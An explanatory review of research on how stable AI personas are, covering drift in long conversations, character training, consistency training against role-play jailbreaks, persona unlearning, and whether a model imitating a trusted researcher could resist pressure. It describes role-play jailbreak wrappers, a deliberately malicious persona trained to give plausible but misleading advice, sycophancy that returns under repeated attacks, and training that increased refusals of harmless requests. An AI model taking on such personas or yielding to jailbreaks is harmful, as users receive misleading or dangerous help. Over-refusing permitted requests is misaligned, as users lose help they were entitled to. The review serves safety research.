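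Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 in 28 messages. The researchers compared short reminders to stay in character, repetition of the full persona, and instructions that another model wrote after checking which symptoms had faded.

| Intervention | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder on a fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
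| Full persona on a fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Specific instructions when the rating drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Giving the short reminder or the full persona only when the rating had drifted worked about as well as a fixed schedule, with reductions of 27% and 38%. The 87% reduction for specific instructions somewhat overstates their benefit, because it covers only the period after reminders could begin to take effect. Over the whole conversation, the median fall was 6.9 points with these instructions and 21.0 without any reminder, a reduction of about two thirds. The model that wrote the instructions also saw the ratings for each symptom, and the researchers judged the result on the same scale, so some of the improvement may come from tailoring the instructions to that scale.

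Part of the decline may also reflect a normal change of topic rather than a loss of character. A real student might describe losing their homework early in a chat and then move on, and the raters saw only the latest four messages. But Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models showed less and less of their persona in free conversation while still describing it accurately when asked, so a personality questionnaire would have missed the drift.

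Reminders can also work for reasons that have little to do with the persona. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the default assistant in long coding sessions. A typical model asked for its favourite programming language in a new chat says it has no preferences, but after hours of coding it may choose Python. On one long session, 17 of 23 models became clearly less assistant-like in this sense. A single short exchange, with a reminder and an example of the right manner, restored the usual style in nearly all the models tested. But results with placebo messages suggested that the interruption itself might account for much of the recovery. Leins and colleagues didn't include a placebo, so their short reminders might have worked partly for the same reason.

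Leins and colleagues warn that "stability is not validity". Their specific instructions steered the model back to how it had played the student in the first four messages, so if it had begun with a caricature of ADHD, the reminders would have preserved the caricature. Correcting a tutor is easier, because its main rule fits in a sentence and another model can check every reply against it. Nobody could write down a particular researcher's judgement so completely, so a monitor would need another way to tell when a model imitating that researcher had stopped making the decisions the researcher would make.

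## Experiments on personas installed by training, and the case of an imitated researcher

If a prompt can't reliably maintain a persona, a company could train the persona into the model. The default assistant is a trained character. In Sandhan and colleagues' study, the model that kept its personality best, ChatHaruhi, was built for role-play, though its training may not be the reason. A fairer test would install the same characters in the same model by different methods and then apply the same pressure to each.

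### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on three small open models in *Open Character Training*. They invented 11 personas, each described in about ten first-person statements. Most differed mainly in manner, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones. Three had more to do with values. One put the flourishing of humanity first, one loved all living beings, and one hid malice in advice that sounded helpful.

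The researchers trained the small model in two stages. First, a larger model answered questions with the persona's statements in its system prompt, and the researchers trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own ordinary ones. Then the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers trained it on both. After this it could play the persona without a description in its prompt. The researchers also installed the same personas by system prompt alone and by activation steering.

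Every version then received 500 ordinary requests, each with one of eight added instructions to drop any role-play or answer in a neutral style. A classifier guessed which of the 11 personas had produced each answer, so a persona that persisted despite the instruction should still have been recognisable.

Prompted personas were particularly fragile and often gave way to a generic helpful assistant. Steering held up much better in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B but did poorly in Qwen 2.5 7B. Fine-tuning did best on average across the three models. The researchers set the steering strength by hand for each model, so steering might have done better with more careful adjustment.

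In a second test, the original model answered the first question as the default assistant, and the fine-tuned model answered when the user asked to hear more. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed personas and wrong guesses.

| Model | After the first training stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
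| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

After only the first stage of training, a single assistant-like answer in the conversation fairly often brought back the default assistant. The second stage made this much rarer, so how well the persona persists depends on the amount and kind of training.

These are good results for training, but they mostly concern how a model speaks. A sarcastic model that stays sarcastic when a user asks for a neutral tone has a robust persona, but it is also ignoring a reasonable request. Nobody in either test tried to replace the persona with an opposite one or argue the model out of a decision.

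There is some evidence that the training changed more than how the models talk. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the malicious version of Llama scored 53.9%, down from 67.4%, while the two benevolent versions lost two or three points. The malicious persona's description calls for plausible but misleading advice, so the model may have learned to give wrong answers even on an exam. The malicious versions of Qwen and Gemma barely changed on MMLU, though both did much worse on a test about common misconceptions. *Character training side effects* reports that most character-trained models took on the intended values, along with some unintended changes.

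### Trained characters in agent work

*Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a retest of ten of these personas outside ordinary chat. In chat, the classifiers recognised them well, with F1 scores of 0.86 to 0.94. When the models worked as agents, calling software tools and finally sending an email, the scores for the emails fell to between 0.29 and 0.55, compared with about 0.09 for guessing.

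Nobody had asked these models to drop their characters. In a follow-up experiment, the agent set-up accounted for most of the decline and the email format for some. The classifiers were trained on chat answers, so they may be worse at detecting a persona in an email. But the decline is large, and a model imitating a researcher would probably do much of its work as an agent.

### Trained values under a harmful persona

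Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. A comparison model received the same amount of ordinary training. The researchers then put persona prompts before health and mental health conversations and scored the answers from 0 to 1.

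| Persona in the prompt | Ordinary training | With training in good traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Harmful medical adviser | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Source of prohibited mental health advice | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Careful medical adviser | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical persona lowered the specially trained model's performance about half as much as the other model's, while the careful persona helped both about equally. The training had made the model harder to push in the harmful direction, not less responsive to personas in general. Health was one of the twelve subjects in the training conversations, though, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't isolated what causes the effect.

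The extra training may also have helped when the researchers later fine-tuned the model on bad medical advice. Its score on a broader test of misalignment fell by 0.08, while a comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

Resistance to jailbreaks and a difference in values do not always occur together. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, built models of up to 3 billion parameters and added short first-person comments to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. In these comments, a well-behaved assistant judged the text against written principles. Some models were trained on the comments throughout pretraining and others only near the end, and all had the same post-training.

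Models trained on the comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest in new moral dilemmas and chose the risky option less often. Models trained on them only near the end showed neither change, but resisted jailbreaks at least as well. Late training apparently strengthened refusal without changing the models' other preferences. The models are very small by current standards, and the dilemmas offered only two choices. Still, the results are direct evidence that a model can have a low attack success rate even when training has barely changed its values.

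### Training a model to ignore the wrapper

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to treat a jailbroken request like the plain request inside it. They collected requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered when they were wrapped in a role-play or other framing. They then trained the model to respond to the wrapped version with the refusal it had given to the plain one. A second method trained the model's internal activations for the wrapped request, rather than its output, to match those for the plain request.

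The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two rows cover harmless requests that look harmful.

| Measure | Before training | Training on words | Training on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Harmful answers, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

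Training on words worked very well against jailbreaks but also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Irpan and colleagues expect that mixing in examples of harmless requests would fix these refusals. The protection against jailbreaks was weaker in the small Gemma 3 4B, where the ClearHarm rate fell from 88.8% to 33.7%. The wrappers included several techniques besides role-play, so the figures don't isolate the effect of personas.

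Some of the trained model's refusals stayed in character. When told to play a boastful expert who never declines a challenge, it kept the boastful tone but gave warnings instead of instructions. Qin and colleagues deliberately trained for this combination, but here it appeared without deliberate training.

The same method could in principle protect an imitated researcher from pressure, by training the model to give the answer it would have given without it. Irpan and colleagues did something similar with factual questions where the user favoured a wrong answer, and the share of cases in which Gemma 3 27B resisted the suggestion rose from 67.8% to 79.5%. But the method relies on the model's answer without pressure being good, so it would also preserve any mistakes in the imitation. Someone must also decide in advance which parts of a prompt the model should ignore, which is easy for a jailbreak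 wrapper but much harder for a colleague's objection, because the objection may be correct.

### Removing a character by training

Developers can also try to make a particular character unavailable. In *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the targets were five undesirable personas: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. The researchers had each model answer the same questions under a prompt for the bad persona and under a prompt for a good counterpart, such as an honest supporter in place of a sycophant. The average difference in activations gave a direction for the bad persona. They then trained the model with this penalty:

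penalty = max(0, s_bad − s_good + m)

Here s_bad is the model's position along the direction when a prompt asks for the bad persona, s_good is its position under the good prompt, and m is a margin. If s_bad is 8, s_good is 3 and m is 1, the penalty is 6, and it falls to zero once training lowers s_bad to 2. A second penalty keeps the rest of the model's activity similar to what the good prompt produces, so that the model still gives a sensible answer.

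On a scale where 100 means no trace of the persona, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 3.6 to 100 for sycophancy and from 3.7 to 100 for impoliteness, even though the prompts still asked for these personas in new wording. Scores on tests of general ability fell by about three to five points. Removal was less complete in Gemma 4 12B, which reached 77.9 for sycophancy.

Repeated attacks brought back some of the behavior that the training had removed. When another model tried five different approaches to each question and the researchers counted only the most successful, Llama's score fell from 99.5 to 75.5 for sycophancy and from 90.5 to 70.5 for hallucination, but stayed at 100 for impoliteness. The drop for sycophancy is a problem for an imitated researcher, because such a model would probably give in through sycophancy. The method also removes only one persona at a time, and an attacker can choose from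 any number of others.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character the company wants Claude to have, allows Claude to play other characters but asks that its own values stay constant. Claude may not meet this aim. Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that flawed training may leave Claude with mistaken beliefs or bad values, possibly without Claude knowing.

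The low success rates of fixed role-play attacks on recent Claude models are consistent with the aim of keeping Claude's values constant across roles, but they mainly measure refusal. Lai and colleagues' dilemmas are more relevant. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with its assigned role less often than any other model they tested, which could mean that its values stayed constant or just that it played the role poorly. A better test would have Claude play a character convincingly and then check its decisions on matters outside the fiction.

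If Claude fully met this aim, it would be a poor choice for imitating a particular researcher's values. It could reproduce the researcher's style and predict their opinions, but it would act on its own values. That might well be safer than a faithful imitation, but it would be a different proposal, because people would be trusting Claude's values instead of the researcher's.

### The argument from jailbreaks to an imitated researcher

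Role-play jailbreaks suggest a simple argument against relying on an imitated researcher:

1. Language models readily take on the characters that people ask them to play.
2. An imitation of a trusted researcher is one of these characters.
3. So another request can replace the imitation just as readily.

The first premise holds for a character's voice but is doubtful for its judgement. In Zhang and colleagues' stories, a persona seldom changed what a character did. Consistency training and persona removal both show that training can also change how readily a model takes on a character. But these doubts don't help the imitation much, because if a request seldom transfers a character's judgement, a prompted imitation may have had the default assistant's judgement all along, and an attacker would have little of the character's judgement to displace.

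Whether the second premise holds depends on how the developer installs the imitation. An imitation that exists only in a prompt is a requested character, and Maiya and colleagues found that such characters break easily. A trained imitation is more like the default assistant. In the odds calculation, training changes the starting odds, whereas a prompt only adds evidence that later text can outweigh.

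The same request can therefore affect two models differently. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned on malicious characters complied with jailbreaks that used matching personas far more often than the original models did. Perhaps a model trained to imitate a careful researcher would be easier to return to that character and harder to make reckless, but the experiment tested only malicious characters.

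The conclusion also assumes, without support from the premises, that a model that easily takes on one character will take on any other as easily. The results from Jagadeesh and colleagues count against this assumption. Their specially trained model responded to a careful persona as much as the comparison model did, but much less to a harmful one.

Someone defending the imitation could add that the default assistant is also a trained character, and that it has become much harder to displace since the DAN jailbreaks. If developers could make the assistant harder to displace, they might be able to do the same for an imitated researcher.

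This is a reasonable reply, but the assistant is easier to protect than an imitated researcher. Developers know roughly which requests the assistant should refuse, so they can collect attacks and train against them, though its resistance still varies a great deal from one kind of harm to another. They have no similar list of what a researcher's judgement should resist, and pressure on that judgement can look like ordinary scientific disagreement.

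An assistant character that is harder to displace could even make the imitation less stable. Developers usually train a new character into a model that is already an assistant, so the model is most likely to fall back on being an assistant. Nathan Lambert, one of Maiya's co-authors, reported in his newsletter Interconnects that Qwen's built-in personality was harder to train out than Llama's or Gemma's. A single assistant-like answer also displaced new personas most often in Qwen.

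The argument therefore works fairly well against a prompted imitation, but it is too hasty against a trained one. Still, the assistant's record does not prove that a trained imitation would hold.

### Testing an imitation of one real researcher

None of these experiments trains a model on one living researcher and then tries to push it away from that person's judgement. Maiya and colleagues invented all their personas, so there is no fact about what those characters would have decided. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes character training as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

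Sturgeon and colleagues' work on historical figures is closer to the case of an imitated researcher. Their fine-tuned model claimed a figure's identity far more reliably than it defended the figure's beliefs. But the model was challenged with only a single remark, and because the figures are dead, its replies can't be compared with what they would have said.

For a better test, experimenters could choose a researcher with a long record of decisions, such as paper reviews or choices between research proposals, and keep some of those decisions out of the training data. They would install the imitation in the same model by prompting, steering, fine-tuning, and fine-tuning with a prompt, then compare each version's decisions with the held-out ones. The informative cases are those where the researcher and the default assistant disagree, because a model that had learned nothing about the researcher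 would get the others right.

Next, every version would face the same pressure: requests to drop the role, examples of contrary decisions, a persistent colleague with bad arguments, and a long stretch of agent work. The real researcher should hear the same arguments, along with some good ones, because a competent scientist sometimes changes their mind, and an imitation that never did would also be unfaithful. It would also help to record whether a version that gave in moved towards the default assistant or towards the view someone was urging on it.

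Both how closely the imitation matches the researcher at the start and how much that changes under pressure would matter. Suppose the researcher and the default assistant disagree on 100 decisions. An imitation that matches the researcher on 60 of them before the pressure and 45 afterwards has lost a quarter of its matches. One that matches on 10 both times is stable, but it was hardly imitating the researcher to begin with.
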